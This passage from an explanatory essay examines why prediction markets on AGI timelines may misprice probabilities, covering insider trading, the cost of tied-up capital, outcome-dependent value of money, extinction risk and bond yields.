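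A closed market tends to stay closed because, as Glosten and Milgrom point out, no information comes out through trading, so the insiders' advantage lasts until they leave or the news gets out some other way. They suggest letting the market maker lose money on some trades and recover it on others. In a prediction market, a sponsor could cover the loss, and some automated market makers cap it at a fixed amount.

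Polymarket's new fees offer a partial test of whether uninformed traders leave. In early 2026 it began charging traders who accept standing offers, starting with crypto contracts and adding other categories over the next two months. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) compares markets before and after the change. It estimates that the fee widened spreads by about 0.8 cents and made trading more one-sided, as would happen if casual traders left and informed ones stayed. But the one-sidedness was already changing before the fee arrived, so only the wider spread is reasonably good evidence of the fee's effect.

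### How uninformed traders pay for information

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, traders buy or sell one share at a time. In Kyle's model (*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, 1985), an insider who knows what the asset is worth chooses how much to trade, while uninformed traders buy or sell random amounts. Market makers see only the combined order and set the price to the asset's expected value given that order.

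The price then moves by σᵥ/(2σᵤ) for each share in the order, where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the asset's value before trading and σᵤ is the standard deviation of the uninformed traders' combined order. Kyle assumed normal distributions, so the formula is only approximate for a contract that pays $0 or $1.

Suppose σᵥ is 20 cents and σᵤ is 1,000 shares. An order for 100 shares then moves the price by one cent. An insider who knows the contract is worth 20 cents more than its price buys 1,000 shares. On average, this closes half the gap and earns the insider $100. Buying more would raise the price of every share in the order.

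If uninformed trading falls to a tenth of that level, 100 shares move the price by ten cents. The insider buys only 100 shares and earns $10. The price still moves half the distance to the true value, so in Kyle's model prices are just as informative in a thin market as in a busy one.

However, Kyle's insider gets the information for free. Someone who had to spend $50 on research to learn the same thing would do it in the busy market but not the thin one. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites a related point from the economists Grossman and Stiglitz that prices can't be perfectly accurate when information is costly, because if they were, nobody could profit from gathering it. Polymarket's AGI contract traded too little to pay for much research.

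People sell stocks to buy houses or pay for retirement, but few people trade Yes shares on AGI for such reasons. In *Who Aggregates Information?*, Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026) argue that prediction markets mostly lack this kind of random trading and that market makers make their money from people who misjudge prices after news arrives. In their sample of Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts, regular market makers made 91% of their profit when contracts resolved and under 9% from buying and selling beforehand.

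Zang and colleagues build a model on this in which market makers post offers only outside the range of prices that news could justify. Informed traders then find no offer worth accepting in the order book and trade with an automated market maker if there is one. Polymarket had no automated market maker in the data, so this part of the model is untested. The finding about profits also comes from bets that last five minutes. A market maker who had to hold an AGI contract until it resolved might wait years for the same profit.

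### Release dates and 2035

Employees of a few laboratories know when the next model is due and how unreleased models have scored on internal tests, but nobody knows whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Adverse selection should therefore be worse on short-term contracts, and the Glosten–Milgrom method gives a rough estimate of how much worse.

Suppose a contract on whether a company will release a model this month has a 44% chance of resolving Yes. The company has already decided, and 20% of traders know the decision. The bid is then 34 cents and the ask is 54 cents.

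The other contract is on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030. Suppose 20% of its traders are also insiders, but they learn of an announcement only a month ahead. The prices Solflare displayed imply about a 13% chance of an announcement per year, or roughly 1% per month. So on a given day there is a 1% chance that the insiders know one is coming, and the rest of the time they trade like anyone else. The next trader buys with probability 60% if an announcement is imminent and 50% if not. The same reasoning as before gives a bid of 43.9 cents and an ask of 44.1, so the spread shrinks from 20 cents to about a fifth of a cent.

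Actual spreads are much wider on AGI contracts that take years to resolve. In April 2026, Kalshi's contract on AGI before 2029 had a bid of 56 cents and an ask of 65. If the prior is 60% and one trader in ten knows the answer, the formulas give almost the same prices, 55 and 65 cents. It is very unlikely that anyone knew the answer, so leaks from AI labs probably explain little of that spread.

Skilled forecasters are a more plausible threat. They would explain the same spread if traders picked the right side 55% of the time. Qin and Yang found that large trades made early in a Polymarket contract's life, which seem likely to come from informed people, were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for all trades. By that standard, a 55% success rate across all of Kalshi's AGI traders would be remarkable. The comparison is loose, though, because Qin and Yang could score only contracts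 that had resolved, and most long AGI contracts have not.

Most informed traders may not be insiders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who analyzed 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and attributed most of the movement of prices toward the truth to 3.14% of them, about 54,000. They flagged 1,950 accounts as possibly trading on secret information. Unlike a leaked launch date, skill could give traders an advantage years before the outcome.

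Long contracts also become short ones as their deadlines approach. An offer posted today might still be standing on the day someone at OpenAI learns of an announcement, so a market maker has to keep monitoring it or withdraw it. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a given date, the same form as the AGI contracts. The figure does not show how far off those dates were.

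Direct measurements do not settle whether adverse selection is worse in short contracts. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, tried to isolate adverse selection in Polymarket's 100 most heavily traded markets, and the median estimate was zero. But the method checks how far the price has moved one minute after a trade, so it would miss an insider whose information came out three days later.

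Dubach also tested whether markets close to resolution have fewer standing offers, as they should if insiders know most near the end. Across 313 markets, the time remaining made no detectable difference after controlling for a market's age, price, volume and category. In contrast, Zang and colleagues cite evidence that market makers in the five-minute bitcoin contracts sharply cut their offers just before a close finish. Most of the markets in Dubach's wider sample were on crypto or sports, so neither result is much evidence about trading by employees of AI laboratories.

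### Whether to ban insiders

Kalshi and Polymarket both announced new restrictions on insiders on March 23, 2026, after two senators proposed a law that could severely limit the industry (Sweet 2026, *Kalshi and Polymarket rush to ban insider trading*, Associated Press). According to Roytburg (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*, the rules also stop employees from trading on contracts tied to their employers. Such a rule would stop an AI laboratory's staff from betting on its next model.

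A ban on insider trading protects market makers and, through narrower spreads, their other customers. In the example with a prior of 0.30, cutting the share of informed traders from 50% to 20% narrows the spread from 44 cents to 17. A ban can also bring in information from outsiders. An analyst whose research raises her estimate from 30% to 38% can't expect to profit from buying at 39 cents, but could if fewer insiders were trading and the ask were 33.

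Losses to insiders can be large. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* (Dubach, 2026) describes a suspected Google insider who won 22 of 23 bets on Polymarket and turned $3 million into $4.15 million in under 24 hours. Some bets also endanger people. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged a soldier who had helped plan the capture of Venezuela's president, alleging that the soldier used classified intelligence to turn a $33,000 bet on the raid into about $400,000. An employee with influence over a launch date might also be tempted to change it to win a bet.

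Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has promoted prediction markets for nearly 40 years, thinks the bans on insider trading are a mistake. "You want them trading," he told Roytburg. "You want the most accurate prices." On this view, the market exists to inform decisions, and insiders have the information. He gives the people who lose to them the same advice as poker players, which is that anyone who can't spot the fool at the table is the fool and should leave.

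Hanson accepts that there are tradeoffs and does not dispute that a soldier's bet can put an operation at risk. Hanson thinks organizations may use contracts to protect their secrets, but that society also lets journalists try to uncover them. Hanson proposes a test: any law that bans government employees from trading should, by the same logic, also ban them from talking to reporters.

The Glosten–Milgrom model supports part of each case. With no informed traders, the spread disappears, but the price stays at 30 cents whatever the truth is, so Hanson is right that someone has to bring information to the market. But the poker advice creates a problem for Hanson's own position, because if the losing players follow it, the insiders have nobody left to trade with.

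A ban on insider trading would harm the public most if a laboratory had privately reached a dangerous capability and only its staff could move the price. In a market on AGI in 2035, a ban would do almost no harm, but it would not narrow the spread much either, because there are hardly any insiders to exclude.

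## Models of long waits and locked capital

A long wait can widen a market's spread even when nobody has inside information, because a bet that pays out in several years has to return more than the money could earn elsewhere. In Maresca's example of a $0.50 contract with a 60% chance of paying out, a five-year wait cuts the expected return to 3.7% a year. Maresca notes that a bond yielding 4% a year would earn more with much less risk. A sensible trader would therefore buy the bond instead of correcting the contract's price.

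### The beliefs that produce no trade

Suppose a Yes share costs P and pays out, if at all, in T years. A trader who could earn an annual return of r elsewhere gives up P(1 + r)^T by buying it. If the trader puts the chance of the event at q, the share's expected payout is q dollars. So the trader buys Yes only if

q > P(1 + r)^T

A No share costs 1 − P and pays out with probability 1 − q, so the trader buys No only if

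1 − q > (1 − P)(1 + r)^T

A trader whose belief meets neither condition does not trade. Page and Clemen (2013) derived this no-trade range in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* for traders who care only about expected profit and hold their shares until resolution.

In June 2026, Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 stood at 45 cents, with 1,294 days (about 3.5 years) left. Over that time, a dollar invested elsewhere at 4% a year would grow to $1.149. Ignoring for now any interest paid on the position, a Yes share is a better investment only if its expected payout is above 0.45 × 1.149, or 51.7 cents, and a No share only if its expected payout is above 0.55 × 1.149, or 63.2 cents. Someone who puts the chance of an announcement between about 37% and 52% therefore has no reason to trade. At 10% a year, the dollar would grow to $1.402, and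 the range would widen to between about 23% and 63%.

The range is always (1 + r)^T − 1 wide, unless it runs into 0% or 100%. Here, that is 15 points for a required return of 4% and 40 points for 10%. Two people who require the same return must disagree by at least that much to bet against each other. Suppose both require 10%, and one thinks the chance is 90% while the other thinks it is 50%. The first would pay at most 64.2 cents for Yes and the second at most 35.7 cents for No. The total is 99.9 cents, just short of the dollar needed to create a pair of shares.

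### Why prices lean toward 50%

When the price is far from 50 cents, the no-trade range is lopsided. If the AGI contract cost 20 cents, a trader requiring 4% would buy Yes if they put the probability above 23%, but would buy No only if they put it below 8%. The range is wider on the No side because a No share would tie up 80 cents, four times as much as a Yes share. A Yes buyer would expect to earn 10% by correcting a price that is two cents too low, while a No buyer would expect only 2.5% from correcting one that is two cents too high.

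This asymmetry is central to the model in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012). Its effect is easiest to see when all traders hold the same belief. The table gives the prices that no trader would bother to correct on a contract with 1,294 days left.

| Belief shared by all traders | Traders require 4% a year | Traders require 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9¢ to 22¢ | 7¢ to 36¢ |
| 50% | 44¢ to 56¢ | 36¢ to 64¢ |
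| 90% | 78¢ to 91¢ | 64¢ to 93¢ |

If all traders put the chance at 10% and require a 4% annual return, the price can stay 12 cents too high but only about one cent too low.

Antweiler's participation constraint also limits the price. Let ψ = 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T, the fraction of a future dollar's value lost by waiting for it. In Maresca's account of the model, traders consider Yes only if 1 − P > ψ, and No only if P > ψ. At 10% a year, ψ for the AGI contract is 0.29, so even someone certain that OpenAI would announce AGI by the deadline would pay no more than 71 cents for Yes.

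Within those limits, a trader with wealth w and risk aversion α buys this many Yes shares, if the result is positive:

(w/α) × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(P/(1 − P − ψ))]

The purchase is zero when q = P(1 + r)^T, the upper edge of Page and Clemen's range. For No, the second logarithm becomes ln((P − ψ)/(1 − P)), and the lower edge also matches theirs. The price settles where the demand for Yes equals the demand for No. Maresca extended the model to traders who can also buy stocks. The extended model predicts a price of about 11.5 cents for an event two years away with a 5% chance.

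Page and Clemen reach a similar result by asking which traders drop out. Suppose 100 traders have equal budgets and each bets all of it or nothing. Thirty think the chance is 50%, 30 think it is 75% and 40 think it is 90%. With no wait, Manski's rule gives a price of 70 cents, because 70% of the traders believe the chance is higher than that. With the AGI contract's wait and a required return of 4%, the 75% group will pay no more than 65 cents for Yes, while the 50% group still wants No at the old price. The price falls to 65 cents, where enough of the 75% group buys Yes to match the demand for No.

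The push toward 50% depends on how beliefs are distributed. When the price is high, a long wait drives away more Yes buyers than No buyers, but each lost Yes buyer would have bought fewer shares, because Yes costs more. In Page and Clemen's model, these effects cancel at first as the wait lengthens if beliefs are spread evenly around the price. The price moves toward 50% if beliefs slightly farther from 50% than the price are more common than those slightly closer. Any symmetric distribution with a single peak away from 50% meets this condition. But opinion about AGI may be split into two camps with few people in between, in which case a moderate wait would hardly move the price.

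The models fit less well at extreme prices. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody should pay more than about 95 cents for a share that takes a year to resolve, yet Page and Clemen found trades above that price. They suggest that some of these buyers enjoy gambling or want to send the public a message through the price. The second motive could matter for AGI markets, since people quote their prices when arguing about how soon AGI will arrive.

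Still, long contracts on near-certainties often trade at a discount. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) describe a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, No cost about 96 cents, offering a return of about 4.2% for locking up money for most of the year. They treat a price as a probability multiplied by a discount for waiting. This works for a share that is almost certain to pay, but the same discount can't apply to both sides of a contract. A Yes share and a No share must together cost $1, so if the wait lowers the price of No, it must raise the price of Yes.

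AGI contracts may be further biased if they pay Yes holders soon after an announcement, as the Kalshi contract with early expiry does. Suppose that an announcement, if it comes before 2030, is equally likely to come at any time until then. A trader who requires a 10% annual return would then buy Yes at 45 cents if they put the probability above 53%, compared with 63% without early payment. The same trader would still buy No only if they put the probability below 23%, because No holders wait for the full term. Early payment therefore tends to raise the price, even when it is already above 50 cents.

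### How far interest helps

An exchange can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest. Kalshi lists a variable rate of 3.5% a year on both cash and open positions. If the AGI contract's price stayed near 45 cents, a Yes share would earn about 5.8 cents in interest by the deadline, and a No share about 7.1 cents.

| Return required | No-trade range without interest | With 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
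| 4% a year | 37% to 52% | 44% to 46% |
| 10% a year | 23% to 63% | 30% to 57% |

Kalshi announced the policy in *Great deal. Bad graphic design*, promising that customers would no longer have to choose between earning interest at a bank and making a trade. That is nearly true for people who would otherwise keep the money in a bank, but people with better uses for it still have a reason to stay out of the market.

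Page and Clemen doubted that paying a bank's interest rate would be enough to remove the bias in long contracts. Intrade, the exchange they studied, paid such a rate on balances above $20,000, and its long contracts were still biased. They pointed out that a skilled trader who expects to make 2% on each bet can earn just over 10% from five short bets in a row, and gives that up by locking the money in one long contract, while a gambler who does the same gives up the fun of betting again.

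The interest is also less secure than a bond's, because the exchange pays it on a position's current value. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at $0.50 and the price then halves. The trader now earns interest on $250 instead of $500, and could still lose the whole stake.

The remaining cost of waiting could explain the gap between 56 and 65 cents on Kalshi's contract on AGI before 2029, whereas leaks from AI laboratories probably can't. Suppose every trader put the chance at 61.5%, earned 3.5% a year in interest and required a return of 7% a year. None would pay more than 56 cents for Yes or more than 35 cents for No, and buying No at 35 cents is the same as selling Yes at 65. Other combinations of causes would fit these prices equally well, but this one doesn't require insiders, and many stock investors expect to earn at least 7%.

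### Selling before the deadline

The no-trade range assumes that traders hold their shares to the end, but they can sell earlier. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of an announcement is 50% and can buy Yes at 45 cents. If the market pays no interest and the trader requires a 4% annual return, holding the share until 2030 isn't worthwhile. But if news raises the price to 50 cents within six months, selling then makes 11%, compared with the 2% the money would have earned elsewhere. A trader who expects news soon therefore only has to consider the wait until the price moves. Page and Clemen acknowledge that their model leaves out sales before the market resolves.

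Selling early is hard because the next buyer also has to wait. Suppose that after six months everyone agrees the chance is 50%, and everyone requires a 4% annual return. With three years left, a new buyer would pay at most 44.4 cents for Yes. Even though everyone now agrees with the first trader, they can't sell to a newcomer at the price they paid. To get 50 cents, they need to find a buyer who thinks the chance is at least 56%, or 67% if that buyer requires 10%. The interest Kalshi pays would lower these figures to about 51% and 61%.

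Being able to sell early can also fail to correct a price that everyone knows is wrong. If a No share costs 96 cents a year before it pays and nobody changes their mind, it should cost about 98 cents halfway through. A trader who buys at 96 cents and sells at 98 earns no more than a bond would pay over those six months, so nobody has a reason to buy more No and push the price closer to $1.

If a Yes holder and a No holder want to leave at the same time, the exchange can cancel their pair of shares and release the dollar behind it, as Polymarket did in five of the 11 trades on its AGI contract. In an ordinary resale, the share changes owners but the dollar stays locked up. Gebele and Matthes describe another way to release money on some Polymarket events with several possible outcomes, only one of which can happen. If there are three outcomes, a trader who holds No on two of them is sure to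 collect at least $1, so Polymarket lets the trader exchange those two shares for about $1 in cash and a Yes share in the third. A market on the year of an AGI announcement could use the same method.

Thin trading makes early sale expensive. Kalshi warns customers that a portfolio's displayed value is not a guaranteed cash-out amount, and its mobile app bases cash-out estimates on the available bids and estimated fees. In April, its contract on whether any company will announce AGI before 2030 had an ask of 62 cents and a bid of 54. Anyone who bought at the ask and had to sell at the bid lost 13% of their money, about what a 4% bond earns in three years.

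The wait helps keep the market thin because the traders who would normally post the offers closest to the price have moderate beliefs, which fall inside the no-trade range. Traders in a busy presidential election market can sell early because there are plenty of others to sell to. On the AGI contracts, a trader who needs the money back may have to accept whatever the one or two active accounts are bidding.

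### Why AI investors may stay out

Required returns differ between traders. In Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model, a trader divides money held outside the market between a safe asset and stocks. The fraction in stocks is (μ − s)/(ασ²), up to a maximum of one, where μ is the return the trader expects from stocks, s is the safe return and σ is the volatility of stocks. The return the trader requires from a prediction market is the average return on this mix.

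Maresca uses the formula to show that people who tolerate more risk give up more return by locking up their money. The formula also implies that optimism about stocks raises the required return. Take a trader with α = 4, a safe return of 4% and a volatility of 16%. If the trader expects stocks to return 10% a year, they put 59% of their money in stocks and require a return of 7.5%. If they expect 20% because of AI, they put everything in stocks and require 20%.

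At 20% a year, a dollar would grow to $1.91 by the AGI contract's deadline. Without interest on their stake, this trader would have to believe an announcement was at least 86% likely before buying Yes at 45 cents. They would not buy No at 55 cents even if they were certain there would be no announcement.

People who follow AI closely and expect AGI soon are also likely to be optimistic about AI stocks, though someone can expect AGI by 2030 and think those stocks are already too expensive. When people hold both opinions, the price of Yes will be too low. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of an announcement at 75% and requires a return of 20% a year, while a skeptic puts it at 30% and requires 4%. The optimist would pay at most 39 cents for Yes, and the skeptic would pay at most 61 cents for No. They can just about trade with Yes at 39 cents, although their average estimate is 52.5%.

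Paying both of them 3.5% interest would make a trade easier, but the price would be between 31 and 42 cents. The interest covers most of what the skeptic gives up by betting but only a small part of what the optimist gives up. Paying interest could therefore attract more money without moving the price closer to the average belief.

Antweiler proposes that the exchange invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns that reflect each trader's attitude to risk. If a stake earned exactly what its owner could have earned elsewhere, the no-trade range would disappear. But the same money guarantees the winner's $1, so if the portfolio lost a third of its value just before resolution, someone would have to make up the difference.

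## Models in which the event changes the value of money

A Yes share pays one dollar if the event happens, but the event may also change how much that dollar is worth to the share's owner. AGI could make most people rich or put many of them out of work, and an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. Traders who agree that an event has a 30% chance may therefore refuse to pay 30 cents for a Yes share, even if the contract resolves tomorrow.

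### Weighting an outcome by what a dollar is worth there

Economists price an asset by multiplying its payoff in each possible future by the value of a dollar in that future, then taking the average:

V = E[M × Y]

Y is the payoff and M is the weight, called the stochastic discount factor. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses a standard form of it, M = β × u′(future consumption)/u′(consumption today). β is the discount for waiting, and u′ is the satisfaction people get from consuming one more dollar's worth, which shrinks as they consume more.

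Yes and No shares pay on the same date, so the discount for waiting can be left aside here. Let p be the chance of the event, and let a be the value of a dollar if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't. Because the two shares together cost $1:

price of Yes = pa / (pa + 1 − p)

For an event with a 30% chance, the prices are as follows.

| Value of a dollar if the event happens | Calculation | Price of Yes |
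|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70) | 18¢ |
| The same | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70) | 30¢ |
| Twice as much | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.70) | 46¢ |

The 18-cent price applies to someone whose consumption would double in a future of shared abundance. Under logarithmic utility, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of a dollar to them, so a Yes share pays out when its owner needs money less. The 46-cent price applies to a hedger, such as a translator whose income would halve if AI took over the work.

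An investor who expects the event to make them rich and a translator who expects it to take away their work can trade in the same market. If both put the chance of the event at 30%, the investor gains by selling a few Yes shares at any price above 18 cents, and the translator gains by buying a few at any price below 46 cents. The market price then depends partly on how much money each group brings.

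The price of an AGI contract is harder to interpret if the event changes the value of money. A price of 44 cents implies a 61% chance of an AGI announcement if a dollar will be worth half as much afterward, and a 28% chance if it will be worth twice as much. Adding more standing offers to the market would not narrow that range.

A private bet from August 2026 has the same problem. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. At face value, the bet favors them if they put the chance above 20%. If such a boom halved the value of a dollar to them, they would need to put it above 33%.

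Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that is even harder to convert into a probability. Karnofsky suspects that AI will dramatically change the world economy but doesn't know whether for better or worse, and the bet covers both cases. He could therefore win when $5,000 is worth little to him or when it is worth a great deal.

### When nobody can spend the winnings

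If AI kills everyone, money becomes worthless to traders, so a is zero and so is the price of a Yes share on extinction. Even someone who thought extinction was 50% likely would sell Yes for a cent, because they would keep the cent if they survived. A price near zero therefore gives almost no information about the risk.

Social collapse differs from extinction because survivors would still want to buy things. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) distinguishes extinction from disasters in which people become poor but assets continue to pay. In those disasters, a safe dollar becomes more valuable. Suppose a collapse has a 10% chance and would make a dollar five times as valuable. If the exchange were certain to pay, a Yes share would be worth 36 cents. If the exchange survived only one collapse in ten, the share would be worth about 5 cents. The price of a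 collapse contract can be far above or far below the probability, depending on whether traders expect the exchange and the currency to survive.

The risk of extinction also affects the prices of contracts that are only about when AGI will arrive. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by a deadline, and in 20% of the worlds where it does, nobody can use the payoff. A Yes share is then useful in 24% of worlds and a No share in 70%. Traders compare the two only across this combined 94%, so the price of Yes is 0.24/0.94, or about 25.5 cents. It is higher than 24 cents because No shares and cash are also useless in the other 6%. The same logic underlies a general result in Andrews and Farboodi that the ratio between the prices of two claims paying on the same date depends only on futures in which money still has value.

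If a dollar were also worth half as much in the worlds where AGI arrives and people survive, the price would fall below 15 cents, less than half the probability that all the traders agree on. The distortion is smaller if the contract pays soon after AGI arrives and the disaster comes years later, because winners then have time to spend the money.

Some online forecasters argue that this "anthropic bias" extends to any contract on an event that makes extinction more or less likely. If traders treat extinction as cancelling the bet, they should price an event E at its probability given survival:

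price = P(E) × [1 − P(extinction if E)] / [1 − P(extinction)]

Suppose a treaty to slow AI has a 40% chance of being signed, and the chance of extinction before the contract pays is 2% with the treaty and 12% without it. The overall extinction risk is then 8%, and the Yes price is 0.40 × 0.98/0.92, or 42.6 cents. Even with a risk this high, the bias is only 2.6 cents, less than a third of the nine-cent spread on Kalshi's contract on AGI before 2029. The direction of the bias may also be unclear, since governments might sign such a treaty because the danger had grown.

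The argument also omits that a trader who expects the world to end loses something by betting on either side, because the exchange holds the stake while there is still time to spend it. The trader could solve this by borrowing the stake, if a lender were willing.

### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson's solution is to trade something people can use shortly before a catastrophe. His Overcoming Bias post *Refuge Markets* proposes tickets that entitle the holder to a place in a shelter. If a trader buys a ticket for $1,000 and other people become worried enough to pay $3,000, the trader can sell it and spend the profit while shops are still open.

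The price of a ticket would also depend on interest rates, general wealth and the local economy. To filter these out, Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* suggests subsidizing a market maker that exchanges refuge tickets for tickets to a holiday resort. An economic boom should raise the price of both. If a refuge ticket goes from trading for two resort tickets to trading for three, people have probably become more afraid.

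Some readers of Overcoming Bias doubted that a shelter would honor a ticket bought five years earlier when other people were at the door. One pointed out that the ticket's price would reflect the end of the world "plus a lot of other stuff". AI poses a further problem. A shelter might protect people from a pandemic or a nuclear war, but if traders expect a hostile AI to reach the people inside, greater fear of AI won't make a ticket more valuable.

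Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on existential risk, accepts that markets might price some disasters this way but doubts they would become accurate. In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, he points out that people who greatly overestimate the risk gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. Overconfident optimists could therefore dominate the market for decades. Armstrong suggests betting on near misses instead, such as accidents in biotechnology or conventional wars involving nuclear powers. These happen repeatedly, so traders would lose money whether they overestimated or underestimated the risk. But someone would still have to estimate how many near misses occur for each catastrophe, and traders couldn't test that estimate.

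### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on the end of the world can work if the optimist pays at the start. In January 2017, the economist Caplan (2017) announced such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for consumer price inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He would also win if someone deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world, but he could not collect the money.

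To find the break-even probability, let r be the annual return after inflation that the $100 could earn elsewhere, and let p be the chance that AI ends the world. The bet is fair when:

100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200 × (1 − p)

| Real return elsewhere | Break-even chance of the world ending |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About zero |

Yudkowsky's side of the bet is better for anyone who puts the chance above the break-even figure. Caplan saw the bet as mainly about whether real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since $100 invested at that rate doubles in 13 years anyway.

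In a comment on the announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. A mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended, so a pessimist who could borrow from a bank at 4% after inflation should do that instead. Someone who could otherwise borrow only at 10% should accept Caplan's money even if they consider AI harmless. Taking the bet is therefore weak evidence of belief, and Yudkowsky warned against reading much into it. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he joked about exploiting this pattern by betting on the outcome he didn't want.

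Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay in 2030. If Caplan sees a 10% chance that Yudkowsky won't repay him even if the world survives, his break-even probability at a 2% real return falls from 35% to 28%. Another commenter noted that this risk may be related to the belief itself, since a person who is sure the world will end has little reason to save for the repayment. Caplan could have demanded $200 as security, but then Yudkowsky would have had less money to spend before the end than if he had never made the bet.

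These problems would get worse with larger sums and between strangers, which may be why such bets are rare. Caplan wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colbourn, who accepted $250 and agreed to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Like Yudkowsky, Colbourn agreed to repay double, but over a shorter period, so his implied interest rate was higher.

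### Why interest rates might reveal expectations about AI

Bond buyers make the same trade in a much larger market, giving up money now for money later. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected advanced AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high, whether they expected it to enrich people or kill them. They concluded from the low rates on 30- to 50-year bonds that either such AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

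Their paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), starts from a textbook equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. People who expect to be much richer later want to save less and borrow more now, which raises the real rate. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the paper's benchmark for AI that transforms the economy safely, gives 31%.

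Extinction risk raises ρ, because people also save less if they may not live to spend the money. An annual extinction risk of 5% adds about five percentage points to the interest rate. A high interest rate therefore can't show whether investors expect abundance or extinction.

Rates would rise much less if investors considered a boom merely possible. If they saw a 10% chance of 30% growth next year and a 90% chance of 1% growth, the same assumptions would give a one-year real rate of about 4.3%, up from 2%. A rise that small could easily have other causes.

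Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and surveys of professional forecasters in up to 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. The average was estimated from ordinary growth, so it may not hold for a jump from 1% to 30%. If it did, real rates would rise by about 15 points, which is half the textbook figure but still very large.

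The evidence on extinction is less direct. The paper cites research in Malawi in which people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. That supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, though someone who expects only their own death may still save for their children.

### Reasons the signal may fail

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth takes different forms, so more growth need not raise rates. Chow and colleagues discuss some exceptions. If AI creates valuable goods that no one can buy today, such as a treatment for aging, people may want to save for them, and a future dollar stays valuable even as incomes soar. The same is true if people care only about being richer than their neighbors. Uncertainty also pushes rates down, because people save to protect themselves against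 bad outcomes.

Another possible reason is that few investors have thought seriously about AGI, and those who have may not control enough money to move the market. Betting against long-term bonds is also risky. Suppose a 20-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment at the end yields 2%. An investor who bets against it makes about 18% if the yield rises to 3%, but loses about 22% if it first falls to 1%, and may have to close the position before other investors change their minds. Someone who expects extinction can't profit once it happens, so they need other investors to agree with them beforehand.

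In March 2026, interest rates still did not reflect the growth that many people in Silicon Valley expect. Halperin discussed this puzzle that month on a podcast, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

Even if interest rates rise, expectations about AI may not be the reason. A Reuters columnist linked higher borrowing costs in 2026 partly to an oil shock and partly to spending on AI, which Goldman Sachs estimated at $7.6 trillion over five years. Companies that borrow to build data centers push up rates now, whether or not AGI arrives.

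### What happened when new models came out

To separate AI from other influences on bond yields, Andrews and Farboodi studied how yields moved around 30 release dates of new AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if news of AI progress makes investors expect faster growth or extinction. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

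Under their simplest model, each release lowered investors' expectations of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of extinction or extreme abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to nearly three points. Unless that estimate kept recovering between releases, it would have had to start at about 3% a year, which seems high for a period when most investors had barely heard of ChatGPT.

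Andrews and Farboodi consider explanations that don't require such gloomy growth forecasts. AI could enrich shareholders while reducing the expected incomes of people who hold safe bonds, or wealthy households could save much of their gains and so bid up bond prices. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, but the cost of insuring against a US default did not respond strongly to the releases.

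*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) later added open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open release, so the combined effect was close to zero. In some tests, the rise around open models was harder to distinguish from the general trend, but the difference between the two groups was more robust.

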